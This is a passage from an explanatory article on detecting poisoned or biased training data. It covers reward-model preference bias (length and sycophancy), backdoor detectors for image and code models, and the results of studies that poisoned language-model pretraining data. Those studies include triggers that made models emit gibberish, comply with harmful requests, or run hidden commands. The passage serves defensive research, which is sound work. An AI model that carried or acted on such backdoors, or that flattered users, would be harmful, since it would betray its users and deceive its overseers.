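| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the reference set | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours in the reference set | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
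| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

Influence was clearly the best of these, but it also flags many pairs that were not planted. To catch 80% of the length-biased choices, a developer would have to accept a false positive rate of 34%, and only about one in seven flagged pairs would be planted. For sycophancy, it would be about one in sixteen.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest detector of length bias, flagging every pair whose longer answer won. That rule catches all the planted choices. The rate at which longer answers win in the untouched reference data suggests that its AUROC would be at most about 0.7, which is higher than that of every method in the table except influence.

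Min and colleagues also asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence detected 5 percentage points more of the length-biased choices than GPT-4o and 26 points more than Gemini. For the sycophantic choices, the differences were 15 and 12 points. Stronger models might well close these gaps.

### What the reference set decides

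The reference set could be small. Accuracy stopped improving after about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy, few enough for a team of experts to label in a few days. But the reference set had to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection with different prompts and newer answers, the AUROC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

The reference set's composition mattered even more. When the researchers used only pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUROC was 0.202, almost the exact reverse of 0.80, and the planted choices ranked as the most helpful in the file. All these reference pairs were real choices from the same source, so the method had no independent measure of quality. It measured agreement with a preference for short or long answers, depending on which the researchers supplied. With a mix of both, the method still detected some of the bias,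 though less well.

The retraining results have the same limitation. The researchers reversed the most suspect choices and trained the reward model again:

| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Accuracy where the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 6.56% most suspect reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% most suspect reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
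| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy rose on the pairs used to compute the influence scores but fell on the others. Across both sets, even the model trained on the original labels was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The length test therefore shows a change in the model's preferences more than an improvement. The sycophancy test is more encouraging, though it used only 321 pairs. Reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic pairs and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the others, an overall gain.

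The best evidence that the method finds real faults comes from a test on Anthropic's data with no planted faults. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspect choices and 100 random ones. They didn't know the original choices, and they could declare a tie.

| Choices examined | Judges preferred the other answer | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
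| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one suspect pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The answer originally preferred was a long one about an app for getting a jump-start, while the rejected answer suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. That preference is hard to defend as a matter of taste. But more than a third of the suspect choices were upheld on review, so reversing them all automatically would introduce many new errors. The 33 disagreements among the random choices also show how often careful people differ about these answers, even when no method has flagged them.

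### When a shared preference is a bias

Min and colleagues define one bias as preferring length "regardless of" quality, and the other as preferring agreement even when it is inaccurate. So showing that people often choose long or friendly answers isn't enough to establish a bias. A beginner may want the extra explanation, and someone who has had bad news may be better served by a kind answer than a blunt one. Min and colleagues accept that some agreement and politeness can make an answer more helpful.

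One reasonable test is whether people would keep their choice if they knew what they had missed. Someone who chose a long answer because it looked thorough will usually change their mind on learning that half of it is false, while someone who wanted more detail and got it will not. A developer can apply this test by checking the facts in both answers and asking again, or by comparing answers of equal length. The test works less well for sycophancy, because some people would rather be agreed with even when they know the answer is wrong. The developer then has to decide whether the chatbot should give them that.

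Using an expert's choices as the reference means deciding in advance which preferences count as errors. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who both judged answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave verbosity a weight of −0.33, while all of Bob's weights were positive. Adjusting Bob's weights with influence scores from 432 of Alice's choices raised how often he agreed with her by 15.8 percentage points. This is useful if Alice is right about verbosity, but her weights came from a setting tuned for a public benchmark of reward models. If the chatbot's users like longer answers than that benchmark rewards, the same procedure would flag their honest choices as errors and train Bob to make worse ones.

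## Marks that poisoned examples share inside a model

The presence of a planted trigger is a matter of fact, whereas people can disagree about whether a preference for long answers is a bias. All of the broker's planted rows have an amount that ends in 77. Once the bank's model has learned to treat that ending as the sign of a good borrower, something inside the model must respond to it. The planted rows therefore share an internal feature that other rows labelled "good risk" lack. A defender who finds this feature can use it to find the rows, even if nobody has yet seen the backdoor in use.

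In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) attribute the mark to how networks learn. A trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so a network lowers its error by amplifying the trigger's signal. Their triggers on CIFAR-10 were as small as one recoloured pixel. Their detection method failed on the raw images, where ordinary differences between pictures hid that pixel, but it worked on features from the network's later layers.

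### Spectral signatures

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ of all the examples with one label, and subtract their average $\bar{R}$ from each.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
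5. Delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons that the defender expects.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

This works only if the poisons add enough variance to determine the direction in step 3. Suppose that the features of a class have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and that poisons make up a share $p$ of the class and all lie a distance $\Delta$ away in the same direction. The variance along that direction is then

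$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the features have unit variance, shifting the poisons by 4 units raises the variance in that direction to 1 + 0.0475 × 16 = 1.76. Every other direction has a variance of 1, so the method picks the right one. If the features follow a bell curve, deleting the examples with the top 7.5% of scores then removes about 94% of the poisons. A shift of 1 unit raises the variance only to about 1.05. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, so the direction of such a small shift would rarely have the largest variance. Even with the right direction, the method would remove only about a fifth of the poisons.

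Tran and colleagues prove a condition that is enough for any distributions whose variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If poisons make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisons and flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples. With 5% poison and unit variance, the shift must be at least $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11 units. That is much stricter than the bell-curve example needs, because the proof allows for any shape of distribution. The required shift also grows as poisons become rarer.

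In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 gave an attack success rate of about 90%. Adding aeroplanes with one grey pixel to the bird class raised the class's largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. Planting cars among the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. Deleting the highest-scoring images often removed every poisoned one, and after retraining, triggered images fooled the network about as rarely as they fool one trained on clean data. The method doesn't identify the target class, so it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, most of them clean, to remove at most 250 poisoned ones.

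### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the observation that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary zero by its shape but labels a stamped seven as a zero because of the stamp, and its inner layers still respond to the features of a seven. Activation clustering takes the last hidden layer's output for all examples with one label and compresses it to a few dimensions. It then divides the examples into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and repeatedly moves each to the average of the examples nearest to it.

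As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The developer therefore needs a further test, such as the *silhouette score*, which compares each example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other. The score is near 1 when the two clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. But variety among clean examples can also produce a high score. If the bank's good risks are mostly young professionals and pensioners, k-means will probably separate those two groups and scatter the broker's rows across both. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many sets of purely clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones.

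SPECTRE adjusts for natural variation in the clean data before it looks for poisoned examples. Suppose the bank's clean good-risk rows have a variance of 9 along the direction that separates professionals from pensioners, and a variance of 1 along the direction of the 77. With 5% poison and a shift of 4, the variance along the direction of the 77 rises to 1.76, but spectral signatures would still pick the other direction because its variance is 9. SPECTRE first *whitens* the features, rescaling them so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variances are then 1 for the professional-pensioner direction and 1.76 for the direction of the 77, so the planted rows stand out.

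But the defender doesn't know which rows are clean, and whitening with all the rows would also scale the 1.76 down to 1. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean variances with robust statistics, on which a minority of outliers has little influence. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that this step is necessary by constructing cases in which filtering without whitening, or with ordinary whitening, never lowers the share of poison. After whitening, SPECTRE computes a score called QUE ("quantum entropy"), which can account for several suspicious directions at once. It then deletes a preset number of examples, including clean ones if that number is too high. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) proposes an attack that SPECTRE detected on some data sets but failed to detect on others, including CIFAR-10.

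### Confusion training and ASSET

Two other methods use a trusted set to change what the network learns. *Confusion training* mixes the suspect data with trusted examples deliberately given wrong labels. If the bank adds its hundred reviewed applications with random verdicts and gives them enough weight, debts and income stop predicting the label, but the ending still does because none of the trusted rows has the trigger. The suspects are therefore the rows whose labels the confused model still gets right. Row 5 should be among them despite its correct label.

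ASSET trains a network to lower its loss on the trusted examples and raise it on the suspect ones. Clean suspect examples resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects largely cancel out for them. The loss on poisoned examples rises because no trusted example links the trigger to its label. ASSET then flags the examples with the highest loss.

### SCR: what trusted examples cannot explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, take up the problem of honest variety again. Their method tries to rebuild each image's features out of trusted images and then studies the remainder:

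1. Train a network on the suspect data, and take the feature vector $h_i$ of every suspect image and of 30 trusted images per class.
2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of the trusted images with the same label that comes closest to it. The weights $\alpha_j$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\,h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j^{\text{trusted}}\Big\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|^2$$

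3. Subtract this average from $h_i$ to get the *residual* $r_i$.
4. Fit two bell-shaped clouds to the residuals of each class, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift $u_c$.
5. Compare the size of $u_c$ across classes. Continue only with classes where it exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median.
6. In those classes, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of $u_c$, and flag it if the score is higher than trusted images would be expected to reach.

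The term with $\lambda$ discourages reliance on a single trusted image. SCR sets the cut-off in step 6 by rebuilding each trusted image from the other 29 and measuring the spread of the resulting scores.

An invented example shows why step 6 uses a direction. Each of the bank's rows has two features, financial strength and response to the ending, and the trusted good risks are (4, 0) and (8, 0). We ignore the $\lambda$ term and assume that the planted rows have shifted the class in the direction of the ending.

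| Row | Features | Closest mix of trusted rows | Residual | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5, planted | (5, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Row 4, planted | (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (−3, 3) | 4.2 | 3 |
| Unusually rich honest applicant | (11, 0) | (8, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The honest applicant is as suspicious as row 5 when judged by length alone. When Yang and colleagues replaced the directional score with length, the average true positive rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and below 26% on the other two data sets.

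They tested SCR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, usually with 1% or 5% of the training data poisoned. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eight dirty-label and four clean-label. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet they used only nine, leaving out three clean-label attacks that didn't reach a success rate of 80% there. The table gives the average true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

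| Method | What it looks for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | shared shift in residuals | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| SPECTRE | outliers after robust whitening | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | as Beatrix, after training that strengthens the backdoor's signal | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| Beatrix | unusual correlations between features | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
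| Confusion training | labels still learnable despite confusion | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| PSBD | changes in prediction when parts of the network are off | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| AGPD | directions of gradients | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| FLARE | separate groups across several layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| SCAn | classes made up of two populations | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |

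SCR found at least 98% of the poisons in each of the 30 combinations of attack and data set. On each data set, every other method missed more than a fifth of the poisons under at least one attack, though it often did very well against other attacks. Confusion training, for example, found all the poisons from one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 but none of that attack's poisons on Tiny ImageNet.

Part of SCR's lead comes from how common the poisons were within the target class. Tiny ImageNet has 500 images per class, so relabelling 1% of its 100,000 images puts 1,000 poisons in a class with 500 clean images. The clean images are then the minority, which misleads methods that look for a suspicious minority. SPECTRE, which was given the target class and the number of poisons, deleted about half of the BadNets poisons in this case along with nearly all of the 500 clean images. On CIFAR-10, where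 1% poison leaves the clean images in a large majority, it found 95% of the poisons. Poisons made up half or more of the target class in 13 of the 16 dirty-label tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SCR doesn't have this problem because its trusted images show what a clean example looks like.

SCR's low false positive rates can also mislead, because the false alarms fall mostly in the target class. In one clean-label test on CIFAR-10, only the attacked class passed the screen in step 5. The false positive rate was 2.4%, or about 1,200 images, which is more than a quarter of that class's clean images. The low rates depend heavily on this screen. Without it, the method would have flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. When the researchers ran SCR with the screen on unpoisoned versions of the three data sets, it flagged nothing.

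They then trained new networks on the cleaned data. As controls, they deleted either exactly the poisons or the same number of random images from each class.

| Data set | Deletion | Accuracy | Accuracy on the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 94.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| | exactly the poisons | 94.9 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| | SCR | 94.6 | 93.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | 74.3 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
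| | exactly the poisons | 74.6 | 89.9 | 0.2 |
| | SCR | 74.8 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | random | 62.9 | 67.6 | 59.6 |
| | exactly the poisons | 63.0 | 88.2 | 1.1 |
| | SCR | 63.1 | 85.8 | 0.1 |

SCR stopped the attacks with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but its networks were 2 to 4 points less accurate on the target class than networks trained after perfect deletion. The missing clean images probably also explain why attacks succeeded even less often with SCR than with perfect deletion, because a network with fewer examples of a class predicts that class less often, whether by accident or because of a trigger.

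Yang and colleagues also tested what would break the method. Three other network designs made little difference, with true positive rates of at least 98.9% and false positive rates below 2%. But when they rebuilt each image using only the nearest trusted image instead of a weighted mix, SCR found just 18% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and none on the other data sets. Very small trusted sets also weakened it, and the true positive rate levelled off at around 30 images per class. At that level, someone has to vouch for 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

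### How reliability varies with the attack

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared twelve older defences with their own method on CIFAR-10, using ten attacks and the settings that each defence's inventors recommend. These are the true positive rates, in per cent, for some of the attacks when all the classes were the same size:

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training | ASSET | RPP |
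|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 93.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 59.6 | 23.1 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Adaptive patch (designed to hide in feature space) | 85.9 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 55.7 | 92.2 |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 61.3 | 45.6 | 82.1 | 52.9 | 95.0 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 12.1 | 9.3 | 22.1 | 92.1 | 96.1 |

Spectral signatures found nearly all the BadNets poisons but hardly any from Narcissus. ASSET was excellent against Narcissus but missed almost half of the adaptive patches, most of which spectral signatures caught. A good result on BadNets therefore doesn't tell a developer whether a detector will work against an unknown attack. Running two detectors with different weaknesses may be safer than choosing one, but their false alarms add up, and ASSET's false positive rate was between 4% and 21%.

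### RPP and classes of unequal size

RPP, or *randomized probability perturbation*, judges each image separately and never looks for a shared mark. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities $p$ change:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|\,p_k(x) - p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|$$

Here $k$ runs over the classes, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise, and Lin and colleagues use $J = 3$ noisy copies. Attackers design triggers that still work after small changes to an image, so the prediction for a poisoned image tends to stay the same. If the largest changes in the three copies are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the score is 0.02. A clean image might score 0.4. RPP flags any image that scores at or below a cut-off, which is roughly the 5th percentile of the scores of 100 trusted images.

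This way of choosing a cut-off keeps the expected false positive rate to at most 5% + 1/101, or about 6%, provided that the trusted images and the clean training images come from the same source and the network treats them alike. The observed rates were often higher, including 16% for Sleeper Agent and 20% for Narcissus in the balanced tests. One likely reason is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones. Networks usually make more confident predictions on images they have trained on, so clean training images can look suspiciously stable.

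Lin and colleagues also offer what they call a certificate. It states that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image if the size of its trigger $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \geq \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The network gives the attacker's class a probability of $p$ when the trigger is present, and chooses that class with a probability of at most $\bar{p}_t$ when the image has only noise. $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, which in practice means the cut-off. With $p = 0.99$, $\zeta = 0.15$, $\bar{p}_t = 0.16$ and $\sigma = 1$, the trigger would have to measure about 2. The certificate assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class on a triggered image. That held for at least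 99.6% of the images they checked. It also assumes that the network has learned the backdoor and that the attacker can't touch the trusted set.

However, the proof shows only that if an image's score is at most $\zeta$, its trigger must be at least this large. It doesn't prove the converse, so a larger trigger might still produce a high score and go undetected. The case for RPP therefore rests on its test results, which are good.

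Those tests mainly examined *class imbalance*. Most research data sets have classes of equal size, while a bank may have thousands of sound loans for every fraud. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, then added a trigger to images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large one. A network that is already biased towards the large class learns such a backdoor more easily. In an extreme case on MNIST, a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough for the attack to succeed more than 95% of the time. The next table gives the percentage of BadNets poisons that each method found.

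| Size of the largest class relative to the others | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training | ASSET | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 times | 55.6 | 56.1 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| 10 times | 35.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| 100 times | 29.7 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 200 times | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |

The variance formula partly explains this, because a few poisons in a huge class add very little variance. At 0.3% of the class, even a shift of 4 units raises the variance only to about 1.05, the same as a shift of 1 unit at 5%. Activation clustering does worse because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it splits the clean images in half. In confusion training, the network predicts the largest class for nearly everything, which makes that class's clean images look as learnable as the poisons.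 ASSET processes the data in small batches, many of which contain no poison. None of this really explains why detection was already so much worse at a ratio of only two to one.

RPP held up best, but not against every attack. At a ratio of 200, it found 41–83% of the poisons, depending on the attack. On ten classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally differ in size, it found 75–87%, with false positive rates of 11–24%. Lin and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of RPP. In one, they used a weaker trigger and raised the share of poison to 10% to compensate. RPP found 99.7% of these poisons with equal classes but only 46.5% at a ratio of 200. In another, they added extra noise to a fifth of the poisons and left those labels unchanged, and detection fell from 90% with equal classes to 60% at a ratio of 200. SCR has had no comparable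 test, since all three of its data sets have classes of equal size.

### Spectral signatures on models of code

Programs are harder to compare than small photographs, because two pieces of code can differ greatly in length and structure yet do the same thing. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models trained to write short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a randomly generated piece of such code, or variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

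Earlier work on code scored examples along the ten directions of greatest variance and deleted 1.5 times as many examples as were expected to be poisoned. The researchers compared this with 28 other combinations of settings, retraining the model each time. The figures are attack success rates after the defence, in per cent.

| Trigger | Share of poison | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
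| Fixed | 5% | 98.3 | 28.1 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Random | 5% | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Random | 10% | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Adapted names | 5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adapted names | 10% | 39.0 | 13.7 |

At 1% poison, both columns would show zero for all three triggers. The best settings were identified only after retraining, so a defender couldn't have picked them in advance. The clearest pattern was in the number of directions. At 1% poison, attacks succeeded on average 11% of the time with ten or more directions and 98% of the time with three or fewer. This fits the variance formula, since a small group of poisoned examples is unlikely to determine the direction of greatest variance but may still show up in the tenth or the fiftieth. With more poison, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

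The share of poisons found was a poor guide to whether the attack survived. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. One reason is that an attack's survival depends more on how many poisons remain than on how many were caught. If 10% of a data set is poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poisons leaves about 1%, which was enough for every attack. But the gap between the correlations persisted among tests with the same proportion of poisoned data. That is hard to explain, because when that proportion and the number of deletions are fixed, either measure can be calculated from the other.

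Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison. Using fifty directions instead of ten lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for adapted names and from 100% to 50% for the random trigger, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used very few triggered functions. The adapted-name poisons that the method missed were longer and more complex than the ones it caught when the features came from CodeBERT, but shorter and simpler when they came from CodeT5. The main directions of variance therefore seem to reflect the length and structure of the code as well as the trigger.

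### Several targets, weak marks and no shared trigger

Nearly all these tests involve one trigger and one target class, and SCR's class screen depends on this. If nine classes have shifts of about 1, with a typical distance from the median of 0.1, and the attacked class has a shift of 4, the attacked class is 30 typical distances above the median, well over the limit of ten. If an attacker poisons six of the ten classes, the median moves to about 4 and none of them stands out. Without the screen, SCR would delete around half of the clean data. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work, and Lin and colleagues exclude them. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that can make a model assign an input to any class the attacker chooses, and spectral scores did not separate its poisons from clean images.

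The mark can also be too weak to use. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, even when the poisoned class was known. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the marks of ten attacks. With 0.3% poison in CIFAR-10, BadNets had a silhouette score of 0.36. Narcissus scored −0.01, so its poisons formed no separate cluster, yet the backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered images. A different measure, which looks for shifts along the directions that best separate poisoned from clean images, gave 1.90 for Narcissus and 2.54 for BadNets, so Narcissus still left a mark that a method could find by looking in the right direction. The poisons from WaNet split into several groups according to each image's original class, so a method that expects one cluster of poisons may miss them.

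A faint mark can mean that the attack failed. On a set of larger photographs, the adaptive patch left almost no mark at a 0.3% poisoning rate, but it worked on fewer than 1% of triggered images. Tajalli and colleagues warn against calling such an attack stealthy, because poisoned examples look clean when the network hasn't learned the trigger.

Some bad data have no shared trigger. Random wrong labels shift in no common direction. Rows with biased labels, such as row 3, share the South district with correctly labelled rows, so a method that found the district would flag both. Feature collisions gather around a target picture, so nearest-neighbour checks are better at finding them. The broker could use the same idea by dropping the 77 and planting a few rows that closely resemble each client, all labelled "good risk". The rows planted for different clients would have little in common, so no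 single direction in feature space would pick out all of them.

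## Poisoned text in language-model training data

The detectors in the previous section compare examples within a class, such as all the pictures labelled "bird" or all the functions that do the same job. Text for training a language model rarely comes with such classes. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of documents that developers collect mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on *instruction data*, which pairs prompts with good answers. A prompt like "write a story about a dog" has countless good answers, so a detector can't flag an answer just because it differs from the answers to similar prompts, as it could with a label.

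Text also varies far more than small photographs do, in language, length, subject and style, so a method that looks for the main direction of variation is likely to find one of these differences and miss the poison. Pretraining sets contain billions or even trillions of words, so an effective poison can be an extremely small share of the data.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of poisoned pretraining data up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

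The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, the researchers used *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

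A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because a rise that large meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The rise exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed for every size with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

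Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

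The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. It also added every poisoned document to the training set without filtering. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish.

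### Later tests with harder behaviours

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried more complex behaviours, and both needed more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to run a hidden extra command once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. Near that boundary, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

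These results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also show that clean examples help the attacker, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often activated without its trigger, which makes it much easier to notice.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) planted a harmful command during pretraining, then gave the models ordinary assistant training on clean data. The backdoor survived, which addresses one of the gaps in the 2025 study. But 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens had only a weak effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the triggered prompts, compared with 20% when the data contained 200 times as much poison (0.1% of the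 total). A different kind of trigger reached 93% at the 0.1% level, but the researchers didn't test it with less poison.

The low-dose results come from single training runs, and one did not fit the trend, with 0.8% success from 20 times as many documents. Even so, they give reason to doubt that the figure of 250 documents, which was enough for one very simple behaviour, applies generally.

The share of poison does matter if an attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share $\varepsilon$ of its pretraining data is corrupt. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

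$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$C$ and $a$ change with the size of the model and the length of training. For a given model, though, diluting the poison with more clean text reduces this kind of damage.

### What a constant count means for a filter

The two kinds of damage place different demands on a filter. Under the power law, a filter that removes 90% of the corrupt text lowers $\varepsilon$ about tenfold, which always reduces the damage. A backdoor tends to work fully once enough poisoned documents get through. If an attacker plants 2,500 gibberish documents and the filter catches 90%, the remaining 250 are still enough to install the backdoor.

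Suppose the defender wants to leave no more than 100 poisoned documents, the number that failed in the 2025 study. If the attacker plants $N$, the filter needs a recall of at least

$$1 - \frac{100}{N}$$

The filter must catch 60% of the poisoned documents if there are 250, 96% if there are 2,500 and 99.6% if there are 25,000. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters need nearly perfect recall. Collecting more clean text doesn't lower the recall needed, and it gives the filter more harmless documents to flag by mistake.

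Some of the methods from the previous section also fail when the share of poison is tiny. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures requires 5% poison to lie about 11 units from the clean data. At 0.00016%, the same formula gives $\sqrt{6/0.0000016}$, or more than 1,900 units. Most real data require less separation than the condition does, but no plausible document would be that far from the rest.

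Defenders have some advantages. Anthropic points out that attackers have to choose their poisoned text first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Attackers also can't be sure that a given web page will end up in the training set.

### Filters that judge the visible text

Developers already filter web text heavily for quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether this filtering keeps out poisoned text posted in the comments under web articles. They took pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and replaced the existing comments with planted ones, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training set. These filters apply simple rules about length, symbols and repetition, then check the language,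 and finally use a classifier trained to recognise good writing.

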